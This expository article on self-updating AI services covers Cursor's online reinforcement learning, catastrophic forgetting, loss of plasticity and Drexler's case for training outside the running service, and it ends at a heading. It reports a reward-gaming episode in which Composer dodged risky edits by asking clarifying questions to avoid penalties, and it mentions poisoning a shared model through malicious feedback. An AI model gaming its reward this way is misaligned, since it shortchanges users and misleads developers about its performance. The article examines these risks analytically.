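# Continual and online learning in AI services, and whether self-updating services become agents

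## What it means for a service to update itself

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a client, with set inputs, outputs and permissions. Examples include spam filters, translation tools and coding assistants. This usage follows Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as a collection of bounded services rather than a single agent. Most services do not learn while people use them. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and stops before release. A self-updating service automatically changes its own weights, or other information it stores, in response to data from its use. Its deployment stream is the inputs, outputs and feedback that it may learn from, and its update rule is the procedure that turns them into a change in the system.

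Two fields of research study services that update themselves. Continual learning means training a model on data that changes over time while trying to preserve its earlier skills. Online learning means updating a model after each example or small batch. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a typical continual learning problem, in which a chatbot takes in new knowledge from the internet every hour. At each step, the researcher draws new training and test data from the current state of the world, updates the model, and scores it on all the test data gathered so far, because users will ask about the past as well as the present.

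### Frozen release and continual updating

A large language model is usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developers train CodeBot on code repositories up to some cutoff date, freeze its weights, test it for safety and capability, and release it. Users work with that version for months before the developers collect feedback and train, test and release a second one. Each version learns only before its release, so a programmer can correct the same mistake a hundred times and that version will still make it.

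AI providers keep a model's weights fixed after release. In its developer documentation, *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier; an improved version gets a new identifier. Praising a chatbot during a conversation doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself, and its developer froze it for competition. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) uses this example to show how early the field settled on training a system first and freezing it afterwards.

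A service's outputs can change even when the model's weights are frozen. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can slightly alter its outputs. Some older Anthropic models also have short aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot, so a client who uses an alias can be moved to a different model without asking.

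Now suppose that the developers never freeze CodeBot's weights. They train, test and release it as before, but the weights change every time a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or types a correction. After six months, the weights differ from those CodeBot had after one month and from those the evaluators examined.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs something close to this. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a great deal of data on which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the update rule with a simplified case. (RL is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.) Say that Tab should offer a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected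 one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore speak up when it should and otherwise stay quiet. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated, since it also allows for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

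The training method, called policy gradient, uses the model's recent choices to estimate which change in the weights would raise the average reward. The estimate is valid only if the model being trained is the one that made those choices, so after each update the company has to release the new version to users to collect new data. Releasing the model is therefore part of training it. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described the process. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

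Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, its larger coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the updated model for regressions with its test suites, and deploys it if the results are good. The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

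### Four levels of learning in use

Changing the weights is only one way for a system to carry experience forward. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems into four levels according to where the change sits and how long it lasts:

- A frozen system carries nothing over. It treats every query independently of every other.
- An in-context learner accumulates information during a session, in the context window (the text that a model can take into account at once), and loses it when the session ends. Any chatbot that can refer back to the start of a conversation does this.
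- A storage-based learner writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. The memory features of chatbots are examples, and so are the files of reusable skills that some agents keep.
- A parameter-based learner changes its own weights, or the way in which its component models connect, and the change persists across sessions.

A system can combine several of these levels, so a frozen model, one whose weights do not change between releases, can be part of a system that learns. Claude and ChatGPT are examples when their memory features are switched on. Only the storage-based and parameter-based levels make a service self-updating, because what the service learns there lasts beyond the session.

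The same scheme has a compact notation. Let z be the system's internal state, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights themselves. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), the distribution over possible outputs given that state and that input. The environment returns some feedback r, and the update rule, which can be written U, produces the next state:

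z′ = U(z, x, y, r).

In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends on x alone. The system may still answer the same question differently on two occasions, but the odds of each answer stay the same, so a tester can estimate them once and rely on the estimate. In a learning system, z changes, so the same question asked in March and in September may draw on two different distributions. The levels differ in which part of z can change: the context, the store or the weights.

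Which part of the service changes matters a good deal, because some changes are easier to undo than others. If CodeBot retrieves a harmful document from its store, someone can delete it. But if CodeBot has learned a harmful pattern, its developers would have to alter its weights to remove it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative holds that nobody knows how to do that reliably. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* makes the same distinction when it describes adoption. Systems that save memories and revise their own instructions are already coming into use, since these changes take comparatively few resources and are easy to inspect and reverse. Routine weight updates are harder to adopt because a team first needs good answers on privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback.

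### Whose experience changes what, and who decides

In-context learning naturally applies to one user. With stores and weights, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, a provider can either keep a separate state for each user or pool everyone's experience in a single model. Per-user updating adapts the service to each user's habits, but it also turns one release into thousands of systems, each with its own history. Shared updating leaves only one current system to examine, although feedback from one person then affects everybody. Transformer considers this a good reason for the present caution, because malicious users could easily make such a model racist. Cursor's updates are shared, though the company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would move it some way towards separate states.

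Updates also differ in who or what triggers them. Developers have always retrained their models, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists the usual triggers: a fixed schedule, a drop in performance, an alert from software that monitors the data for changes, a change elsewhere in the pipeline, or a person's decision. In this taxonomy, retraining typically replaces the whole model with a new permanent version, whereas continual learning alters part of it and lets the changes accumulate. The paper adds that the distinction is not always clear, because a developer who retrains in small increments, and restricts each one to protect old skills, is in effect doing continual learning.

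Pacchiardi and colleagues instead ask whether the system changes without a deliberate act each time. They exclude new releases by a provider and one-off fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) started by a user, because neither is continuous and autonomous. By that standard, CodeBot in its never-frozen form is clearly self-updating, but a model that its makers replace twice a year is not.

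Composer is harder to classify. Each version serves users for a few hours with fixed weights, and the next version must pass a test suite before release, as in periodic retraining. But the updates are trained on data from the model's own use, and the cycle can repeat several times a day. For most purposes, it seems right to treat Composer as a self-updating service that tests each update before release. A client who reviewed it on Monday would probably be using a different model by Tuesday, tested only by the company.

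### Three meanings of fixed scope

People who defend services often say that a service has a fixed scope, meaning that it stays as it was at release. The phrase covers three things. The first is the set of tasks a client may request. CodeBot, for example, writes and corrects code but does not give legal advice. The second is the set of actions the service may take, such as reading files, running commands or sending data over a network. The software around the model usually enforces these limits. The third is the behaviour that evaluators observed in tests, where CodeBot refused to write malware and wrote secure code by default.

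Pacchiardi and colleagues provide some terms for distinguishing these. They describe a system's behaviour at a given moment by a profile of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or being honest). The profile excludes tools, permissions and integrations, which they call affordances. It also excludes particular factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record that the system has memorised, which can matter a great deal in one conversation and not at all in the next.

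A weight update changes a service's profile but need not change its task set or permissions, as an episode with Cursor's Composer model shows. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Composer's task was still to edit code, and nothing in the account suggests that its permissions changed, so a reviewer who checked only the task description and permissions would have found nothing wrong.

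Conversely, an administrator can give CodeBot access to a production server without altering its weights. The results of its behavioural tests will still be accurate for what they measured, but a mistake would now do more damage. The three change together only in more ambitious designs. If a system can rewrite its own architecture, which Pacchiardi and colleagues also count as parameter-based learning, an update might add a tool or let the system take on a new kind of task.

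The released model file can also stay fixed while a service learns. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main problem with learning in deployment is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Benchmark reports, red-team reviews (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of stored weights, and ordinary retraining produces a different set. Many released models store each weight as a 4-bit code, which is one of sixteen possible values with a shared scale, so an interval of finer values rounds to the same code. Liu and colleagues write new knowledge only inside those intervals. This changes the served weights, but rounding them again reproduces the released file. On published models, the method stored 83 to 99% of a body of real facts.

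The file then stays the same, but the model's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the updated model computes a different function, and they do not claim that the tests of the release carry over to it. Their method lets the operator subtract the update at any time and return to exactly the model that the reviewers approved. This is valuable, but it is a much weaker guarantee than keeping the scope of the model's behaviour fixed.

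### The question

This matters because a frozen service often gets worse at its job as the world drifts away from its training data. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answers stay the same, as when CodeBot's users take up a programming language that was rare in its training data. In concept drift, the right answers change, as when a function that was safe to recommend in January has a known security hole by March. Correcting concept drift usually takes freshly labelled data and is expensive. Language models are also subject to prompt drift, where people change the way they talk to them, and alignment drift, where safety or cultural standards change but the model's behaviour does not.

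Some services also face opponents, such as spammers and malware authors, who can probe a frozen filter until something gets through and then keep using the same method until the next release. Updating the filter while it is in use would shorten that interval and help with drift, but evaluators would no longer have tested the system in use, and their results would gradually become outdated. Whether a service can learn from its own use and remain the bounded service its clients agreed to depends partly on how the learning changes it. A service that learns from the effects of its own outputs, or from opponents who respond to it, might become an agent, meaning a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world.

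## How updating a network erases old skills and uses up its ability to learn

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. When CodeBot trains on this month's corrections, it changes some of the weights it uses for older tasks, which can damage skills that nobody meant to change, including refusing harmful requests. Researchers call an abrupt loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Another failure, loss of plasticity, usually develops more slowly. After long enough training on changing data, a network gets worse at learning anything new.

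Stability is a network's ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is its ability to learn new ones. A model that never changes is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Most methods in this section give up some of one to get more of the other, which researchers call the stability-plasticity tradeoff.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set correctly. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

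McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network a memory test designed for people, in which they learn a list of paired items and then a second list that pairs the same cues with new partners. After the amount of practice on the second list that made people forget half of the first, the network remembered almost none of it. Adding units, changing the learning rate and freezing some connections didn't help enough. The network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it could store both and lost the first only because it trained on them in sequence.

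Networks can lose old skills because of how they learn. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. If the training data cover only the new task, the loss depends only on that task, so nothing in the calculation stops gradient descent from changing weights that the old task needs.

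A network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show this. Suppose that its losses on an old and a new task are

L_old = ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²]

L_new = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)².

After learning the old task, the network has weights (1, 1), where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 2. The old loss is a hundred times more sensitive to w₁ than to w₂. The new loss depends only on their sum, so gradient descent increases both weights equally and stops at (2, 2). The new loss is now 0 and the old loss is 5.05, of which 5 comes from changing w₁.

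Most of that damage was avoidable. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 solves the new task perfectly, and one such pair, about (1.02, 2.98), has a loss of only 0.2 on the old task. Gradient descent didn't favor that pair because all of them fit the new task equally well. A large network has far more weights than it needs for any one task, so it probably also has solutions to the new task that leave the old one nearly intact, but it is hard to get training to find them.

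### Ways to protect old skills, and what they cost

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how steeply the old task's loss rises near its minimum when the weight moves.

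In the example, F is 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂. With λ = 1, training now ends at about (1.02, 2.80). The old loss is about 0.16 instead of 5.05, and the new loss is about 0.016. The network has learned the new task almost entirely through w₂, the weight that the old task hardly uses.

The unequal stiffness is essential. If both springs had the average stiffness of 5.05, training would end at about (1.28, 1.28), with an old loss of 0.41 and a new loss of 1.03, which is worse on both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw much the same with images of handwritten digits. A uniform penalty protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second, while their weighted penalty let the network learn both. They also trained a game-playing agent on ten Atari games in sequence. It learned several games with the penalty but never more than one with ordinary training, which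 kept its total score below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at all ten.

In the example, the penalty equals the old loss exactly, which makes the method look better than it is. In a real network, the penalty approximates the old loss only near the old weights, and it treats each weight separately even though the weights' effects depend on one another. The developer also has to store an old value and a stiffness for every weight. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the computation needed for exact Fisher values grows with the number of possible outputs. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 150,000.

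Replay is more direct. The developer mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, so the total loss again includes the loss on those tasks. This requires storage and repeated computation, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the stored data must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that preserving everything by replay becomes increasingly delicate because modern language models go through many rounds of training. Someone who builds on another company's model may not have the original data at all. The network can then generate substitute examples and train on those, but this takes computation and preserves only what the network can still produce. How long a service keeps old examples also matters if people attack it, because an attacker can reuse a trick that the service has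 forgotten.

Distillation needs no old data. It trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, this keeps the student close to its old behaviour while it learns. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes a recent version called self-distillation fine-tuning. The student writes its own answer to a question. The teacher, a slowly changing average of the student's past weights, sees the question together with a worked solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of the student's answer. The developer has to keep a second copy of the weights and generate new answers throughout training. A teacher that resembles the old model can also hold back changes that the developer wants.

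Adapters are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), restricts the mathematical form of the changes so that they take few numbers to store. If each task has its own adapter, learning one task can't overwrite another, and the operator can remove an adapter that misbehaves. But the number of adapters grows with the number of tasks, the service has to work out which one each request needs, and training one adapter doesn't improve the others. Using one adapter for everything avoids these problems but causes forgetting again, because every update then affects every input. A small adapter can also hold only a limited amount of new knowledge.

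### Loss of plasticity

Even if a developer solves forgetting, the network may learn less from each new batch of data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this separately from forgetting. They trained a network to tell apart two categories, such as cats and houses, from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They then trained the same network on another pair, and continued for thousands of tasks. For each task, the network passed through 1,200 training images 250 times and took a test on 200 new images of the same two categories. Since it never had to remember earlier pairs and the tasks were equally hard on average, a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

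On the early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they did worse. Dohare and colleagues saw this pattern across many network designs, optimizers and settings. Accuracy often rose over the first tasks before it fell, so in a short trial the networks could have seemed to be improving.

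Their second experiment resembles a service that keeps adding categories. An 18-layer network learned to classify five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories that advantage was gone, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. Replay would not have fixed this, because the network was already training on all the old data.

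The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and a standard algorithm performed worse after each change. The algorithm also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every attempt. A learner's behaviour affects the data it receives, so the data can change even when the environment does not.

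Inside the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning that they almost never became active. Others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It tracks the usefulness u of each unit with a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|,

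where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the sizes of its outgoing connections. A unit with weak output or weak connections scores low. Its replacement starts with outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb the network, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. Replacements are rare. In the image experiment with 100 categories, a layer of 512 units lost about one every 200 updates.

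This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and largely maintained the robot's ability to adapt. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks, but that gradient descent alone won't prevent it.

Later studies agree more about the problem than about its cause. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made plasticity loss worse, but *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) recommends it as prevention because it keeps units from getting stuck in a range where they stop responding. Normalization can't always separate units that have already become identical, but continual backpropagation did restore learning in that case. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that combinations of remedies,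 usually a penalty on large weights plus something else, tend to work best, which suggests several causes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found the problem less serious when the data changed gradually than when they jumped from one task to another, and many services face gradual change.

Dohare and colleagues could not afford a systematic test on large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) took a step toward one by testing eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary table. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured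 how quickly it learned.

All the models eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest first improved by more than 1.5% on the researchers' measure. Bigger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so a model ten times larger could go through less than ten times as much training before declining. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed together rather than presented in turn.

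Commercial models are far larger than these, so we can't reliably predict from the trend when a real service would run into trouble. A service that updates for a few months may never be noticeably affected. One that keeps training the same weights for years might be, and its operator could watch for the problem with the same kind of test, by periodically training a copy on something new.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

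Language models usually learn new tasks in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Training on the model's own current answers is called on-policy training. Cursor trains Tab and Composer this way.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a larger model on a robot task. With reinforcement learning, scores on older abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new task but substantially lowered scores on the older abilities.

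Their explanation uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The further a model's answers on the new task moved from the original model's, the more it forgot. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images, and 71% in the language models. A model that learns from its own answers can only strengthen answers it already gives some of the time, so it tends to settle on a solution near its starting point. In the two-weight example, this would be like picking a pair that adds up to 4 and disturbs the old task little.

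Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in the image experiment. They worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the original model's behaviour and used those labels for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, at least in that small network, forgetting depends more on the solution the network reaches than on the algorithm used to reach it.

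Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 8 billion weights. They also attributed reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. Many reinforcement learning systems explicitly penalize moving away from the original model, but removing this penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the starting model had generated still caused a lot of forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and this takes less computation than generating them at every step.

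*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-weight model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits (groups of components that carry out particular computations) but learned the new task more slowly.

Joshi and colleagues dispute the conclusion that on-policy training is the main factor in limiting forgetting. They argue that earlier researchers chose settings that did well on the new task without considering the effect on old ones. In one test of tool use, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on older abilities. They also repeated the case where Chen and colleagues had seen supervised fine-tuning forget most. With better settings, it matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot essentially nothing.

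Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves and found that the model failed to learn the new task well enough, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the difference, since smaller batches allow more small steps in each pass. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared many settings for each method, so poor tuning can't easily explain their whole result.

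Joshi and colleagues' own results still give on-policy training some advantage. They compared self-distillation, which is on-policy, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using settings chosen to balance old and new abilities. The two methods performed about equally on science and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When losses were limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. On-policy training therefore seems a safer default, but careful supervised training can come close to it on some tasks.

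An operator can learn little about forgetting from a good score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training process itself, such as the size of the weight changes, and didn't find one, so the operator has to test the old abilities. The choice of test matters because most of the damage was to tasks where the model writes an answer, including code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. The operator may not need the full set of tests, since three of the nine groups were enough to pick the same settings.

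### Changing fewer weights

Another approach is to limit how much of the network each update can change. Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, only a few of which are used for each token. Their method, sparse memory finetuning, updates the slots that the new data use heavily and ordinary text uses rarely, and freezes everything else. They taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when all the weights could change and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

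In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model of half a billion weights and got a less impressive result. With sparse updates, the model forgot less but also learned less. Training it this way on medical exam questions raised its accuracy on them by 2.5 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on general trivia by 0.4. The gain was 4.6 points and the loss about 6 with LoRA, compared with 5.4 and 9.3 when all the weights could change. The memory layers also made the model about 10% larger. Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of training, which may explain part of the difference.

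A network can also update different parts at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, some faster than others. Hope, an experimental design based on this idea, did better at continual learning while staying competitive as a general language model. The paper describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room. If that is right, a better design can control what the network forgets but can't prevent forgetting entirely.

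Liu and colleagues developed a method for hiding updates inside the rounding of a released model. After four successive updates, the model could recall only 31% of what it had learned in the first. Each update used up a constant fraction of the remaining capacity, so about 90% of the total would be gone within twelve updates.

A model that can't recall a fact may not have lost it completely. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts in sequence and checked the earlier ones after each update. Sometimes a model no longer used a fact in its answers but still gave it a higher probability than it did before learning the fact. Testing only a model's answers can therefore overstate how much an update has erased.

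### Weights, external memory and different kinds of change

A service can avoid these problems by leaving its weights alone and writing what it learns to an external store. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a broad move from weights to stores, and from stores to the context window. New entries don't overwrite old ones, but as a store fills up, outdated documents crowd the search results, poor entries accumulate, and the service becomes less consistent from one session to the next. A store therefore needs a procedure for deciding what to delete.

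*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared methods of both kinds under four patterns of change. Most of its tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, with eight ways of updating it. Two change written text and leave the weights alone. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice. Two others are forms of supervised learning, ordinary fine-tuning and a form of self-distillation with the previous stage's model as the teacher. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SDPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, both learn from the model's own scored answers. The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress context into a small component and a temporary weight change, respectively.

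| What changes | Test | What worked | What did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Tool use, then finance questions, then biology | Self-distillation, the only method to end at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned some changes without losing stable facts | Self-distillation struggled to learn the changes |
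| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company filings, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation and Cartridges held up on future years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on future years |
| The results of the model's own actions | Chains of dependent steps in an email program | ACE and supervised fine-tuning, the only methods tested | Success still fell as the chains got longer |

No method did well in every setting. Staying close to the previous model helps preserve useful knowledge but makes it harder to replace an answer when a fact has changed. Reinforcement learning can make that correction when the reward is clear. But luck often decides whether a prediction about share prices is right, so there the same algorithm rewards mistakes.

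Some of the results are weak. In the main Wikipedia test, self-distillation appeared to damage facts that hadn't changed, and the score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The damage disappeared after the researchers removed edits that only changed formatting or wording, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Self-distillation still didn't learn the changed facts, nor did most of the other methods, but GRPO and SDPO improved modestly. The apparent tradeoff between learning new facts and keeping old ones came largely from messy data and strict scoring.

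The share-price result needs similar caution, and its broad pattern is more believable than its exact ranking of methods. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, but each year had only 50 test filings, and towards the end of the sequence only one future year was left. That is about 31 correct predictions per year, where coin-tossing would give 25. The study also used different learning rates for different methods, and Joshi and colleagues' results show how much such choices can affect a comparison.

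The email test most resembles a service in use, because each step depends on what the model did before. A typical chain was creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular message. On three-step chains, a written playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model completed none of these chains at first. After training on successful examples from a stronger model, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Updating the weights and updating the text both helped, but neither stopped success from falling as the model's earlier actions accumulated.

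## The case for learning outside the running service

Forgetting and loss of plasticity both come from training the same weights repeatedly. They do less harm if the training happens on a separate copy, which the developer can test and throw away if it is worse than the version in use. Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence*.

Drexler's book-length report describes general AI as comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of services that together could do anything a general agent could. The collection can extend to new tasks because developing a new service is itself a service. Much of the earlier writing on AI safety instead described a single agent that pursues long-term goals and improves itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services.

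Drexler offers the model both as a description of how developers already work and as advice to keep working that way. The argument about learning is only one part of the model, so a reader can accept that services should learn between releases and still doubt that services will outcompete general agents.

### Learning and competence

Intelligence can mean the ability to learn, as when people call a child intelligent, or the ability to do things, as when they call an expert intelligent. The two are easy to confuse because they go together in humans. Drexler asks us to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and doing so would still take intelligence.

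Separating learning from acting is standard practice in AI. A released model is frozen, so it does not learn while it acts. A model in training can learn from records of what other systems did, without acting itself. Any number of copies can acquire a new skill by downloading it.

A system that has to learn in order to work also has to be changeable, so it might be unstable, which matters for safety. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a research conference keynote, warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

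Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) restates the idea as "train, then deploy" and adds that developers can audit and filter what a system learns from. If someone fed CodeBot a series of malicious corrections, central training would give the developers a chance to find them in the data set before CodeBot learned from them. A CodeBot that learns immediately would already have changed its weights.

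### Pooled experience

Stability alone would be a weak argument, since a service that never improved would become less and less useful. Drexler also argues that central training is faster, and his main example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and its developers used the whole fleet's experience to improve the software for every car. A car that learned only from its own trips could not have competed in performance or safety.

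The arithmetic is simple. Say that CodeBot mishandles a rare situation that one copy meets, on average, once in 1,000 days. A single copy would typically need almost three years to come across it. A thousand copies meet it

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

time a day on average. The chance that at least one of them meets it on the first day is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 63%, and by the end of the first week it is about 99.9%.

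In general, N copies gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one copy would take, and a single training run serves them all. They also need less human help per copy. If a person has to give advice whenever a copy encounters something new, supervising one isolated copy could be intolerable, but a large fleet needs each piece of advice only once.

Drexler reasons that if a service has N copies and its developers correct an error as soon as the first copy meets it, no other copy will make it, so any particular copy has at most a 1/N chance of making it. Copies that learned only from their own experience would each have to make the mistake themselves. In the CodeBot example, about 300 of the 1,000 copies would make it within a year.

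For this to work, the copies must do similar tasks, the correction must be prompt, and somebody must notice the error. A programmer who rejects a bad suggestion leaves a record of it. But if the programmer accepts code with a hidden security hole, there is no record of the error, and a thousand copies may spread the hole before anyone learns about it.

These advantages are why Drexler thinks "self modification" should not be the default model of how AI systems improve. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. A programmer can write a chess program without getting better at chess. Drexler accepts that the term may be natural when new code automatically replaces old code and it is convenient to treat the whole process as internal to the system. He objects on practical grounds, because in many applications developers will get better results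 by collecting data from many copies, training centrally, and testing the upgrade before they deploy it.

Pooling is a reason not to have copies learn separately, but it does not by itself favour frozen releases. A service with one shared set of weights could learn continuously from all its users and get the same 1/N speed-up, though without the test before release. The argument against continuous shared learning therefore rests on the value of testing.

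### Developer, training system and product

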